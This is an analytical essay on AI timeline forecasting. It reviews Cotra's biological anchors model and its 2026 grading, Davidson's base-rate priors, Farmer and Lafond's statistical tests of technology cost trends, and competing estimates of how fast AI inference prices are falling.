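F is the computation the system performs in the equivalent of one second of human thought, and P is the number of parameters. K·P^α is the number of training examples it needs, where K and α come from scaling laws fitted to earlier machine-learning projects. H, the effective horizon, is how many seconds of experience each example takes, which depends on how long the system must wait to learn whether it did well. That wait is a second for someone playing a slot machine and may be ten years for someone founding a company.

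Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible. She argued that short horizons would be enough for much useful work. For instance, a customer-service call lasts a few minutes, but a program can often choose a suitable reply without looking ahead to the end of the call. A transformative system, however, might need abilities that natural selection shaped over generations lasting years. Her median estimates for training ranged from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP, depending on the horizon.

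She also considered three estimates that didn't start from the size of a network. The table shows Alexander's rounded figures for all six estimates and the weight she gave each.

| Anchor | Training computation (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| Neural network, horizon of minutes | 10³⁰ | 20% |
| Neural network, horizon of hours | 10³³ | 30% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
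| Neural network, horizon of years | 10³⁶ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10 per cent covers the possibility that all six anchors are too low. The lifetime anchor is the same calculation that Erdil later used for a person's first 30 years. For the evolution anchor, Cotra multiplied the 10¹⁶ seconds that animals have had neurons by 10²⁰ animals alive at any time and 10⁵ FLOP per second per animal. The last figure assumes every animal is a nematode worm, because nematodes vastly outnumber all other animals. The genome anchor treats the genome as the set of parameters that evolution had to find, on the theory that evolution searched among compact genomes rather than whole brains.

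The last step was to estimate when the training run would become affordable, which gave the forecast date. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so a run of 10³³ FLOP would have cost ten quadrillion dollars. Cotra expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years, and better algorithms to halve the amount required every two to three years. She also expected spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to about 1 per cent of GDP.

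### Where the growth rate came from

In a passage reprinted in Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Cotra says that she had done very little research on algorithmic progress when she estimated it, and had spent less time on it than on any other main component of her model.

Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They took six image classifiers (programs that label what is in a picture) published between 2012 and 2019, trained each until it matched the performance of AlexNet, the 2012 model, and counted the FLOP used. The 2019 model needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months.

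The paper also cited mixed integer programming, a much older field that looks for the best plan when some of the choices must be whole numbers, such as how many lorries to send. On fixed hardware, the time commercial software took to solve a standard set of these problems halved about every 13 months between 1996 and 2017. A third source was Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), which covers problems such as scheduling and factoring large numbers. Cotra had not examined it in detail, partly because Grace wrote it largely before the boom in deep learning. Cotra relied instead on Paul Christiano's summary, which put the halving times at 13 to 36 months.

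She chose a slower rate than most of this evidence suggested. Image classification and integer programming are narrow problems with clear benchmarks, and large groups of researchers could work directly on improving the scores. Nobody had trained a transformative model, so nobody could measure the computation that one required or work directly on reducing it. Progress would have to come from improvements made for other purposes, and perhaps on several problems at once. She therefore lengthened the halving time to two to three years, and warned that there was "massive room for judgment" in the adjustment.

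This reasoning about how AI differs from the reference class was careful, but it moved the forecast in the wrong direction. Alexander reports that later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress varied by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks. Matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already made the simplest improvements, while researchers at the frontier of AI still had many left to find. The estimated speed also depended on how progress was measured. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu later estimated that the halving time was about nine months even in image classification.

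### The 2026 grading

In his 2026 review, Alexander reports that effective compute has grown about 10.7-fold a year, against the 3.6-fold that Cotra expected. Each year developers used 3.6 times as much computation, and better algorithms let each unit of computation achieve 3.0 times as much. (The first figure matches Cotra's expected total by coincidence.) Cotra was close on spending and on the price of computation, but she did not account for training runs getting longer. Her largest error was in algorithms, which improved by about 200 per cent a year rather than the 30 per cent she expected. On a logarithmic scale, this error accounts for about three-quarters of the shortfall.

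Alexander took his figures from a report card that John Crox published in 2025, and Crox had taken his from Epoch. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, which appears to be this report card, mainly grades a later model by Tom Davidson, who was also at Open Philanthropy. In 2023 Davidson extended Cotra's framework to include research feedback, in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI. The report card puts the growth Epoch measured at about 12-fold a year, against 2.5-fold in the original version of Davidson's model. The size of the error depends on which model one grades and how one combines Epoch's estimates, but on either account growth was several times faster than expected.

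The measured rate is uncertain. According to the report card, algorithmic efficiency is much harder to measure than physical computation, and better algorithms may not act as a simple multiplier on computation. An improvement might help with some tasks and not others, or help large training runs more than small ones.

Alexander goes on to say that Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 with Epoch's numbers, which matches current expectations. The report card does reach 2030, but the growth figures account for only about half of the change. On their own, they move the date at which AI could do all economically valuable tasks from 2040 to late 2034. The rest comes from cutting the computation required for full automation from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³². That cut rests on an estimate that AI systems of late 2024 could do about 2.5 per cent of AI research tasks, which, according to the report card,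 is hard to ground in evidence. With both changes, the model gives late 2028. The 2030 figure is a mean across several scenarios. The central one, which already allows for slower growth as training runs become too expensive, reaches full automation in 2027 or 2028, the aggressive one in 2026 and the conservative one in 2035. The agreement with current expectations is weaker support for the framework than it looks, because one of the two corrections was partly a judgement about how close AI already was.

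### How much each borrowed number mattered

Under the simplifying assumption that effective compute grows by a constant factor g each year, a tenfold error in the estimated compute requirement moves the forecast date by 1/log₁₀(g) years. That is about 1.8 years when compute grows 3.6-fold a year, and about one year when it grows 10.7-fold.

GPT-3 took around 10²³ FLOP to train, so in 2020 a requirement of 10³³ FLOP was ten orders of magnitude away. Closing that gap would take 18 years at the expected rate and just under 10 at the measured rate, a difference of about 8 years. Cotra's median is later than this calculation implies because she expected spending growth to slow after 2025 and gave weight to requirements well above 10³³ FLOP. The measured rate could not continue indefinitely either, but the calculation is good enough for comparing the errors.

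The penalty Cotra took from the engineering gap was one order of magnitude, but it enters her formula twice, because a system that performs ten times as much computation also has ten times as many parameters and needs more training examples. If the need for examples grew in proportion to parameters, the penalty would raise the training requirement by two orders of magnitude. Removing it would then bring the date forward by 3.6 years at the expected growth rate, less than half the effect of correcting the growth rate.

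The engineering gap did little damage largely because Cotra used so little of it. *Open Thread 422*, another post on Alexander's blog, quotes her estimate from the device comparisons as about 2.5 orders of magnitude, give or take one. If she had applied all of it, the penalty would have added as many as five orders of magnitude to the training requirement, or 9 years at the expected rate.

Cotra's adjustment to the borrowed growth rate explains only part of the error. Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time is equivalent to algorithms improving about 1.7-fold a year. If Cotra had used it unchanged and kept her other assumptions, she would have forecast that effective compute would grow about 4.7-fold a year and cover the ten orders of magnitude in 15 years. That is three years sooner than with her own rate, but five years later than with the measured rate. Even the fastest rate she considered,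 a 13-month halving time, is much slower than the threefold yearly improvement that Epoch measured.

In 2022, Alexander tested Cotra's model in a common way, by changing several assumptions at once, but this failed to reveal the problem. He changed the weights on the anchors, lowered the spending limit from 1 per cent of GDP to 0.1 per cent, and assumed slower economic growth, a slower fall in the price of computation and faster algorithmic progress. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, and he concluded that the changes didn't do much. But the faster algorithmic progress was offsetting the slower trends, and the halving time he used for it, 18 months, was more than twice the measured figure of under eight months. Changing one input at a time over a wide range would have shown how much the forecast depended on each.

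Alexander also noticed that four of the six anchors gave dates within twenty years of 2050. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had a median of 2052, and a survey of 352 AI experts gave 2062. But all six anchors relied on the same forecasts of price, spending and algorithmic progress, so a mistake in any of these would shift all six dates in the same direction. The agreement among the anchors was therefore no check on those shared forecasts, including the one that turned out to be most wrong.

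Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had identified this weakness before the grading. He thought the model was overconfident because it used single fixed values, instead of ranges that changed over time, for the rates at which computation became cheaper and algorithms improved. He also correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed, though he had two more years of data than Cotra. The blogger Nostalgebraist similarly complained that an elaborate model can depend on one or two numbers, but he was mainly worried about Moore's law and mentioned algorithmic progress almost as an aside.

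### A penalty with no date

In a comment that Alexander reprinted in 2026, David Schneider-Joseph pointed out that most of the device comparisons had little to do with the state of machine-learning algorithms in 2020. Comparing a dialysis machine's energy use with a kidney's would have given Cotra much the same penalty twenty years earlier or later. Alexander hadn't heard the point before and asked whether everyone had missed it.

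The objection exposes an inconsistency in the model. Cotra set out to estimate how much computation a transformative AI would need with the algorithms of 2020, and she expected that amount to halve every two to three years. Algorithms would therefore improve between 100-fold and 1,000-fold over twenty years, so a constant penalty cannot be right at both the start and the end of that period. At the measured rate of improvement, the discrepancy over twenty years would be more than nine orders of magnitude.

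Schneider-Joseph's point applies to only part of Cotra's reasoning. The comparison between a computer chip and the brain would have looked very different in 2000, but that difference reflects progress in hardware, not algorithms. Cotra also compared AI systems with animals, and that comparison does change as AI improves, although it is hard to judge how impressive an animal such as a honeybee is. The point does apply to what she took from other technologies. It also suggests a way to check any penalty of this kind, which is to ask whether the evidence for it would be different if AI researchers had made no progress.

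### Whether the brain is the right yardstick

Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in his essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that an AI need not use computation as a brain does, so the amount a brain uses is a poor guide to how much an AI will need. An AI might need far less once somebody found a better design. He also expected new methods to appear before the 2050s, and doubted that a steady rate of algorithmic progress would account for their effect.

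Alexander illustrated the worry with a Victorian scientist who wants to predict when people will travel through space. The moon travels through space, so he measures its diameter, notes how ships have grown from kayaks to ocean liners, and calculates when they will be as big as the moon. His measurements are real, but size isn't what makes space travel possible. Computation is more relevant to AI than size is to space travel, since larger training runs do produce more capable systems. But the analogy still casts doubt on treating the brain's total computation as the endpoint.

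Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, replied that much of Yudkowsky's criticism concerned assumptions the report did not make. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agrees with most of the specific weaknesses he has heard but still finds the method useful for setting limits on plausible dates. On this view, the evolution anchor matters as an upper bound. If developers can eventually afford as much computation as all of evolution used, they should be able to find intelligence by brute-force search, even without a better method. Even that anchor gave about a 50 per cent chance of transformative AI this century.

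This supports the anchors more than the dates, because converting a range of computation into a range of years requires a growth rate. In 2020 the evolution anchor was 18 orders of magnitude above the computation used to train GPT-3. Constant growth would close that gap in 32 years at the expected rate, but in 17 at the measured one. The method also set a weak lower limit, since training runs passed the lifetime anchor of 10²⁴ FLOP by 2023 without producing human-level AI. Cotra had thought this outcome likely and had given that anchor a weight of only 5 per cent.

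The limits are also less useful to anyone who believes the brain has some important design that AI lacks. In a comment beneath *A review of the Bio Anchors report*, the reviewer argued that uncertainty about the amount of this "special sauce" may dominate the debate on timelines. People who think there is a lot of it may be almost unmoved by Cotra's calculation. The reviewer leaned toward that view and wanted more work on estimating the amount. Erdil's bounds on the search for a better learning algorithm are one attempt to estimate it.

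Events since 2020 have so far partly supported both sides. Alexander thinks that progress has been fairly smooth and came mainly from larger training runs, and that no new approach of the kind Yudkowsky seemed to predict has appeared. But he also credits Yudkowsky with a sound reason for expecting earlier dates, namely that either existing methods would succeed sooner than Cotra thought or researchers would find new ones in the meantime. If current expectations of early AGI are right, the first possibility was correct.

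The evidence on the effective horizon is less clear than Alexander suggests. Cotra's horizon is how long a system must wait for feedback during training, not the length of the tasks the finished system can do. She thought a system trained with short horizons could do long tasks made up of short pieces. Alexander rules out her shortest horizon because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds, but growth in the length of tasks AI can complete does not settle which horizon its developers needed.

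### One bad parameter or a bad method

Alexander concludes that Cotra understood the problem well but that "mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project". He says that correcting her estimate of algorithmic progress alone would have brought her forecast very close to current ones. Critics replied in 2026 that the forecast had a more fundamental problem.

A critic on LessWrong compared Cotra's report with the rough estimates people make by multiplying several guesses together. If each of five guesses is off by a factor of two, and the errors are independent, the answer will typically be within a factor of five. But this works only if every guess is connected to the quantity being estimated. The critic took the nematodes as a sign that Cotra's reasoning had lost that connection, because the computation inside individual worms has no obvious bearing on how humans evolved. Averaging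 such a number with others does not make it relevant. Alexander replies in effect that this didn't matter, because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out and the middle one alone gives almost the same date. That defends the result, but it also means the more exotic anchors contributed little to it.

The same critic thought that the method had already changed. Since 2024, developers have made large gains by letting models do more computation while answering, which is known as test-time compute. GPT-5 probably took no more than about ten times as much computation to train as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had taken about a hundred times as much as the one before. Cotra's model covers only training, so it misses these gains. Alexander acknowledges the change but considers it too small to matter on a scale of many orders of magnitude. Another participant agreed with him, arguing that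 long answers soon cost more than hiring a person. Even if they are right, training computation is a less complete measure of progress than it was in 2020.

A commenter on Alexander's review suggested a less flattering explanation, that a date around 2050 may have felt reasonable at the time, and that if Cotra had used a faster rate of algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted something else to keep the answer respectable. Alexander had considered this but came to doubt it, because Hernandez and Brown's was the only suitable study available, and even if she had rounded their estimate up instead of down, the date would still have been much too late. The commenter replied that she had more freedom than that, because when she revised her forecast in 2022, she made about five changes that brought the date forward, and none of them was a simple increase in the rate of algorithmic progress.

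Cotra's 2022 revision shows that the same framework could produce earlier dates, but not that she had steered it towards later ones. Cotra (2022) recalls in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* that the model's original median of about 2050 was close to her overall view at the time, partly because other ways of thinking about the question gave her little reason to depart from it. By 2022 her median was 2040. An outsider can't tell whether the model shaped her view or the reverse.

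Both sides of the main dispute draw too sharp a line between parameter and method. Cotra needed a rate of algorithmic progress for a kind of system nobody had built, so she had to take it from narrower problems and guess how the two differed. Any forecaster using her method would have faced the same gap in the evidence. The part of her method that has held up is measuring progress in effective compute, which has tracked improvement reasonably well since 2020. Using a single borrowed value for its growth, with no range around it, was an avoidable mistake.

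### A base rate from earlier research goals

In 2021 Davidson tried a much simpler approach in *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines*, another report for Open Philanthropy. A prior is a probability assigned before considering more detailed evidence. Davidson asked what someone should believe about AGI if they knew only when research began, how much effort had gone into it, and how often comparable projects succeed.

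His starting point was Laplace's rule of succession, an eighteenth-century formula for estimating the chance of an event from how often it has happened so far. After n failures and no successes, the rule gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) on the next attempt. This implies a chance of one half on the first attempt, which is absurd for the first year of research on AGI. Davidson replaced the half with a base rate from other fields. If the chance in the first year is 1/m, the chance after n years without success is:

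1/(m + n)

Each year without success lowers the estimate slightly, because it is some evidence that the goal is hard. His central first-year chance was 1/300, and he counted from 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field. By 2020, researchers had gone 64 years without success, so the chance of success in 2021 was 1/364. The chance of no success in the sixteen years from 2021 to 2036 is 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379. Everything cancels except 363/379, which leaves a 4.2 per cent chance of AGI by 2036. The same calculation gives 18 per cent by 2100.

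Davidson's final estimates were about 8 per cent by 2036, with a range of 1 to 18 per cent, and about 20 per cent by 2100. The 2036 figure is higher than in the worked case because he also tried measuring effort by the number of researchers and the amount of computation. Both were growing quickly, so the sixteen years to 2036 would contain far more attempts than the previous sixteen.

The result depends heavily on the base rate. Davidson considered first-year chances between 1/1,000 and 1/100. Under the calendar-year rule, these give chances of 1.5 and 9 per cent by 2036, a sixfold difference. The starting date hardly matters, though it looks just as arbitrary. Assuming that serious research began only in 2012, with deep learning, raises the chance by 2036 from 4.2 to 5 per cent.

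He took his base rate from several reference classes, including ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build, technologies that transformed society, and famous mathematical conjectures. Critics could call this reference class tennis, because the classes have little in common. A mathematical conjecture has a precise statement and a clear moment of proof, while people still argue about what would count as AGI. Failures are also easier to find in some classes than in others. Mathematicians keep lists of unsolved problems, but nobody keeps a complete list of technologies that engineers hoped to build and abandoned, so a class of ambitious technologies is likely to contain too many successes. A class of technologies that transformed society contains only successes, so it can be used to estimate how often such technologies arrive, but not how often attempts to build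 them succeed.

Davidson's forecast for 2036 cannot be scored yet. In the version that counts calendar years, the chance of AGI in the next year has fallen from 1/364 in 2020 to about 1/370, because each year without AGI counts as another failure, whatever AI systems learned to do in that year. The version that counts computation instead responds to larger training runs, but not to what those runs achieve. Davidson presented the figures as a starting point for people to adjust using other evidence, and his own 2023 model, which used such evidence, gave a date around 2040.

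## Statistical tests of cost trends across dozens of technologies

Cotra gave no range for the growth rate she borrowed, but researchers at Oxford and the Santa Fe Institute had already worked out how wide such a range should be for technology costs. They collected yearly costs for dozens of products, from transistors to beer, forecast each product's costs from its own earlier record, and measured the forecast errors. If very different technologies deviate from their trends in the same way, a forecaster can put a margin of error on an AI trend without knowing what drives it.

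### Two laws of falling cost

The generalised Moore's law is the claim that a technology's cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each year. It extends the original Moore's law for transistors to hard disks and to many products that have nothing to do with computing, though most of these have improved far more slowly. The formula is:

p_t = p₀ e^(μt)

Here p₀ is the starting cost, p_t is the cost t years later, and μ is the yearly rate of change, which is negative when the cost is falling. For solar panels, μ has been about −0.10 since 1980. At that rate, a panel that costs $100 today will cost about $90 in a year and $37 in ten years.

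Wright's law, also called an experience curve, ties cost to the number of units that producers have made. It dates from a 1936 study of aircraft manufacture by an engineer named Wright, who was no relation to the brothers. Cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles:

p = p₁ x^ω

Here x is cumulative production, p₁ is the cost of the first unit, and ω is a negative number. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, put ω at −0.38 for solar panels. Each doubling of cumulative production therefore multiplies the cost by 2^(−0.38), or 0.77, a fall of 23 per cent. A $100 panel would cost $77 after one doubling, $59 after two and $7 after ten, when cumulative production would be about a thousand times its starting level.

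The two laws have different implications for policy. Under Moore's law, a government that wants cheap solar panels can only wait, but if experience causes costs to fall, the government can make them fall faster by buying panels.

### Forecasting years that have already happened

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested the generalised Moore's law on 53 technologies. They treated cost as a random walk with drift:

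y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

In this equation y is the natural logarithm of the cost, μ is the drift (the average yearly change in y), and n_t is that year's random shock. The size of a typical shock is the technology's volatility, K.

The more common approach is to draw a straight line through the logarithms of past costs and extend it. This assumes that after an unexpected rise or fall, the cost will soon return to the line. In a random walk, such changes are permanent, so next year's forecast starts from the latest cost. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

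Their test was a hindcast, in which a method forecasts past years using only earlier data. Starting from a past year, they took the latest six years of costs and averaged the five yearly changes to estimate the drift. They then extended this drift up to 20 years ahead and compared each forecast with the real cost. They repeated this for every technology and every possible starting year, which produced 6,391 forecasts.

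They also worked out how large the errors ought to be if the random walk were correct. For a forecast t years ahead from m yearly changes, the expected squared error is:

E[(error / K)²] = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (t + t²/m)

The error is measured in logarithms, and K is the forecaster's estimate of volatility from the same record. The term t comes from future shocks, which accumulate year by year, and t²/m comes from misjudging the drift, which affects every year of the forecast. The fraction in front allows for the uncertainty in estimating volatility from a few observations.

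Suppose a forecaster has data on five yearly changes and wants to predict five years ahead. The bracket is 5 + 25/5 = 10 and the fraction is 4/2 = 2, so the expected squared error is 20. With twenty yearly changes, the bracket is 5 + 25/20 = 6.25 and the fraction is 19/17, so the expected squared error is about 7. The square roots of these errors are 4.5 and 2.6. For a technology as volatile as solar panels, where K is about 0.15, the forecast will typically be wrong by a factor of two with the short record and 1.5 with the long one. Even with an unlimited record, it would typically be wrong by a factor of 1.4, because future shocks can't be predicted from past data.

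The actual errors grew with the length of the forecast as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, apparently because shocks in neighbouring years tend to push in the same direction. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this with one extra number, which they applied to every technology. Once they divided each error by the size that the revised formula predicted for it, the errors followed the same bell-shaped Student distribution across technologies and forecast lengths.

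That agreement is partly due to fitting, since they chose the extra number (0.63) to make the errors match. The average of the values they estimated from individual technologies was only 0.25, and their statistical tests rejected it. But adjusting a single number gave them little room to force a fit across twenty forecast lengths, and it was possible that no value would work. They also found that forecasts based on longer records had smaller errors, up to the 16 yearly changes they could properly test. This is expected if each technology keeps to its own rate, because if rates drifted, including older data would make the forecasts worse.

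Progress had a slight tendency to be slower than forecast over long periods. For forecasts up to 11 years ahead, this tendency could easily have been chance, and beyond that the amount of data falls quickly.

### Similar errors, very different rates

Costs therefore fell roughly exponentially for all the technologies, though at different rates, and the forecast errors grew in a predictable way. The table converts some of Farmer and Lafond's estimates into more familiar terms.

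| Technology | Yearly fall in cost | Years to become ten times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 57% | 2.7 |
| Hard disks | 44% | 4.0 |
| Transistors | 39% | 4.6 |
| DRAM (computer memory) | 36% | 5.1 |
| Laser diodes | 30% | 6.4 |
| Polyester fibre | 11% | 19 |
| Solar panels | 10% | 23 |
| Wind turbines (Denmark) | 4% | 58 |
| Milk (United States) | 2% | 115 |

None of the 53 falls between laser diodes and polyester fibre. Five technologies became at least 30 per cent cheaper each year, and the other 48 managed 11 per cent at most. The average is about 10 per cent, which is faster than nearly everything in the slow group and about a third as fast as the slowest member of the fast one. It would be a poor forecast for either. To use these rates for AI, a forecaster has to decide beforehand whether AI belongs with computer hardware and DNA sequencing or with polymers and milk, and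 the statistics can't make that decision. (Theories about the complexity of designs try to explain why some technologies are so much faster.)

Even the 53 technologies are a favourable selection, because Farmer and Lafond started with 66 and dropped the 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including crude oil, American corn, gas pipelines and nuclear electricity. The inflation-adjusted price of coal has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years with no overall trend, and in 2013 it was about the same as in 1890.

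The first commercial nuclear plant opened in 1956, and solar panels were first put to practical use two years later, on a satellite. A forecaster in 1960 could reasonably have grouped both as promising new ways to make electricity. By 2013, the cost of a watt of solar capacity had fallen by a factor of about 2,330, while American nuclear electricity had generally become two or three times more expensive. Experts predicted nuclear costs no better than a trend line would have. For several decades, their forecasts for the United States were too low by a factor of about three.

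Nobody knows at the start of a technology's history whether it will end up among the 53 or the 13. The error formula doesn't depend on the direction of the trend, so it may well work for nuclear power too, but Farmer and Lafond tested it only on technologies that had improved. Forecasters can use their study to judge how much to trust an established decline in cost, but not to estimate how likely a new technology is to get cheaper.

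Another pattern relevant to AI is that technologies that improved faster also improved more erratically. A straight line (volatility K = 0.02 + 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement) accounts for 87 per cent of the variation in volatility. Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect this, but they suggest that investors may face a trade-off between risk and return, or that rapid improvement amplifies fluctuations.

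This relationship gives a rough margin of error for Cotra's growth rate. Hernandez and Brown's image classifiers improved by about 0.54 a year in natural logarithms over seven years. On Farmer and Lafond's line, that rate corresponds to a volatility of about 0.43, which the error formula translates into a typical five-year forecast error of nearly a factor of five. If algorithms improved threefold a year, their five-year gain was about 16 times what the old trend implied, or a little under two typical errors on a log scale. Nobody has tested the formula on algorithms, so this is only an indication.

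The method works best where a long record exists. Farmer and Lafond used 33 yearly changes to forecast the price of solar panels from 2013. Their central forecast was that prices would keep falling by about 10 per cent a year, with a 5 per cent chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. They cautioned that a constant yearly rate may be a fair description only over spans of 50 years or less, because studies of computing that begin long before the transistor have found that improvement sped up.

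### Whether making more of something makes it cheaper

Lafond and colleagues tested Wright's law in the same way on 51 of these technologies and compared it with Moore's law. Forecasts from Wright's law were only slightly better, even though they used the true production figures for the years being forecast. A real forecaster would have to estimate those figures, which would add further error.

The two laws perform alike because production usually grows exponentially. If cumulative production grows at a steady rate r, then a cost that follows Wright's law also falls at a steady yearly rate, and the two are linked by a simple identity:

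μ = ω × r

For solar panels, ω is −0.380 and r is 0.318. Their product, −0.121, matches the yearly rate of cost change that Lafond and colleagues measured directly. Production can jump from year to year, but cumulative production smooths out the jumps, so it tracks time closely. Other studies differ on which law is better. *Technological Parasitism* (Coccia, 2019) cites a 2013 study of 62 technologies in which Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind, and a 2016 study of 28 technical fields that described Moore's law as more fundamental.

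Technologies also differ widely when progress is measured against units produced rather than years. Costs fell with each doubling of cumulative production by about 5 per cent for wind turbines, 11 per cent for polystyrene, 38 per cent for computer memory and 44 per cent for transistors. The figures for milk and cars exceed 80 per cent, but they are not very informative because output of both grew so slowly that cumulative production would take decades to double. The estimate for milk also depends on a correction for production before the records began. Early studies suggested a standard fall of 20 per cent per doubling, which some forecasters still use. Lafond and colleagues think this figure almost surely reflects which products people happened to study.

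None of this shows that production causes costs to fall. Lower prices attract more buyers, so the influence could run the other way, or production and costs could each be trending over time. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) examines the question using American military production during the Second World War. According to a summary by INET Oxford, where Lafond and Farmer worked, the war makes a good natural experiment because the armed forces' demand for equipment had little to do with its price, which removes most of the reverse influence. Production also rose steeply and then fell, so output, cumulative output and time stopped moving together and the researchers could estimate their effects separately.

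*Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), a study of factories that built weapons and equipment in wartime, concludes that production experience and the passage of time contributed roughly equally to falling costs. If the same split applied to solar panels, a doubling of production would by itself cut their cost by about 12 per cent, rather than the 23 per cent expected if experience explained the whole decline. The study is the best evidence available that making more of something makes it cheaper, but the split may be quite different for software than for wartime manufacturing.

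Anyone applying Wright's law to AI must also choose how to measure cumulative production. It could be the number of models trained, the amount of text they have generated, or the number of chips in use. These have grown at different rates, so the same fall in price would give a different ω for each. Moore's law avoids this problem because it relates cost to time rather than to production.

### What the sample leaves out

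Farmer and Lafond say they chose their data mainly by what was available. Much of it comes from a database that other researchers had assembled from published experience curves, which tend to cover products that got cheaper. Lafond and colleagues warn of a "strong sample bias" that limits how far their results apply elsewhere.

Roughly three-quarters of the 53 technologies are industrial chemicals and metals, many of them from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. Most of these records cover fewer than 20 years and stop at about the same time. The common distribution of errors therefore largely describes mid-century chemical plants. Farmer and Lafond repeated the analysis 10,000 times with half of the sample removed at random, and the results barely changed, so the finding doesn't depend on a few odd cases. But removing technologies at random doesn't correct the sample's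 bias, so the check can't show how the results would change if technologies that nobody recorded were included.

Like most cost data, these datasets leave out technologies that failed, including any that reached the market but sold too briefly to leave a usable record. Their absence makes falling costs look more common than they are. It probably also makes forecast errors look smaller, because the data exclude forecasts that extended the trend of a product that later collapsed. The surviving technologies are a fair comparison for the prices of AI systems that people already pay for, because those systems have passed the stage at which most failures occur. But transformative AI has no price yet, and a forecaster trying to predict whether anyone will manage to build it would want data on the missing failures.

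The sample also contains few fast-improving technologies, the kind AI forecasters most need. Only five of the 53 technologies improved at a rate comparable to computing, and three of those (transistors, memory and hard disks) are parts of the same machine, the computer.

Changes in product quality also make cost trends harder to measure. A kilowatt-hour of electricity is the same today as it was in 1950, but televisions have improved, and Farmer and Lafond had no practical way to correct for such improvements. They regard their results as a lower bound on how well the method could do with better data. A new AI model can be better than last year's at almost everything, so most of the work of measuring AI cost trends is correcting for quality.

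### The price of a fixed AI capability

AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. To measure progress as the cost studies do, researchers have to track the price of the same product over time. They usually do this by choosing a fixed score on a benchmark (a standard test) and tracking the price of reaching it.

In 2025, Epoch AI reported the steepest price declines. According to its *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, with large differences between tasks. The price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score, with a median of about 50-fold.

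Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the cost of achieving a given benchmark score fell much more slowly, by between 5-fold and 10-fold a year. They used three benchmarks, covering graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics and software engineering. For each model, they calculated the cost of running the whole benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens used by the lowest price any provider charged. They estimated the trend using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost.

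In 2026, David Roodman and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI wrote that the cost of AI was falling 13-fold a year, and that AI was getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology. The 13-fold figure matches Emberson and Roodman's estimate of how fast the cost of completing tasks with AI has fallen since 2023.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, got a very different answer using a price index like those statistical agencies use for computers. Zhu combined 4,605 benchmark scores into a single scale of capability, matched it to 21,024 posted prices, and estimated how the price of a model of given capability changed from month to month. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token fell by about 40 per cent a year, but Zhu could not establish that the price per completed task had fallen.

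The table compares these estimates with the rates for the older technologies that got cheaper fastest. Each rate is the number of times cheaper the product became in a year.

| Estimate | Times cheaper per year | Time to become ten times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI (2025), per token, median | 50 | 7 months |
| Epoch AI (2026) | 13 | 11 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, per benchmark run | 5 to 10 | 12 to 17 months |
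| Zhu, per token | 1.7 | 4.5 years |
| Zhu, per completed task | no clear fall | – |
| DNA sequencing | 2.3 | 2.7 years |
| Transistors | 1.6 | 4.6 years |

By most of these estimates, AI is getting cheaper faster than any technology in Farmer and Lafond's sample, though Zhu's estimate has its cost falling about as fast as the transistor's.

### Why the AI estimates disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from whether prices are measured per token or per task. Newer models often write out long reasoning before they answer. If the price per token halves but a model uses three times as many tokens, each answer costs 50 per cent more. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* links the longer outputs to reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, which teaches models to make good use of them, and notes that harder tasks often need more steps anyway. Gundlach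 and colleagues counted the tokens used, and give this as one reason their estimate is lower than Epoch's 2025 estimate. Their data also start a year later, which leaves out what may have been an unusually fast early period, and include almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

Zhu's result per task is weaker evidence than it appears. He applied token counts from a single set of measurements in the summer of 2026 to every earlier month, and his data cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Emberson and Roodman's study. All the margins of error include zero, but they also include a fall. Zhu says his figures can't test Emberson and Roodman's.

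The level of performance makes an even larger difference. Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by their scores on the science questions and found that, over the same period, the cost of a score in the highest group fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of one in the lowest group fell only 1.7-fold. A capability that only the most expensive model has today can become cheap very quickly once smaller models catch up, but prices have little room left to fall once small models have had a capability for years. An estimate of the rate of decline that focuses on recent achievements will therefore be much higher than one that covers the whole market.

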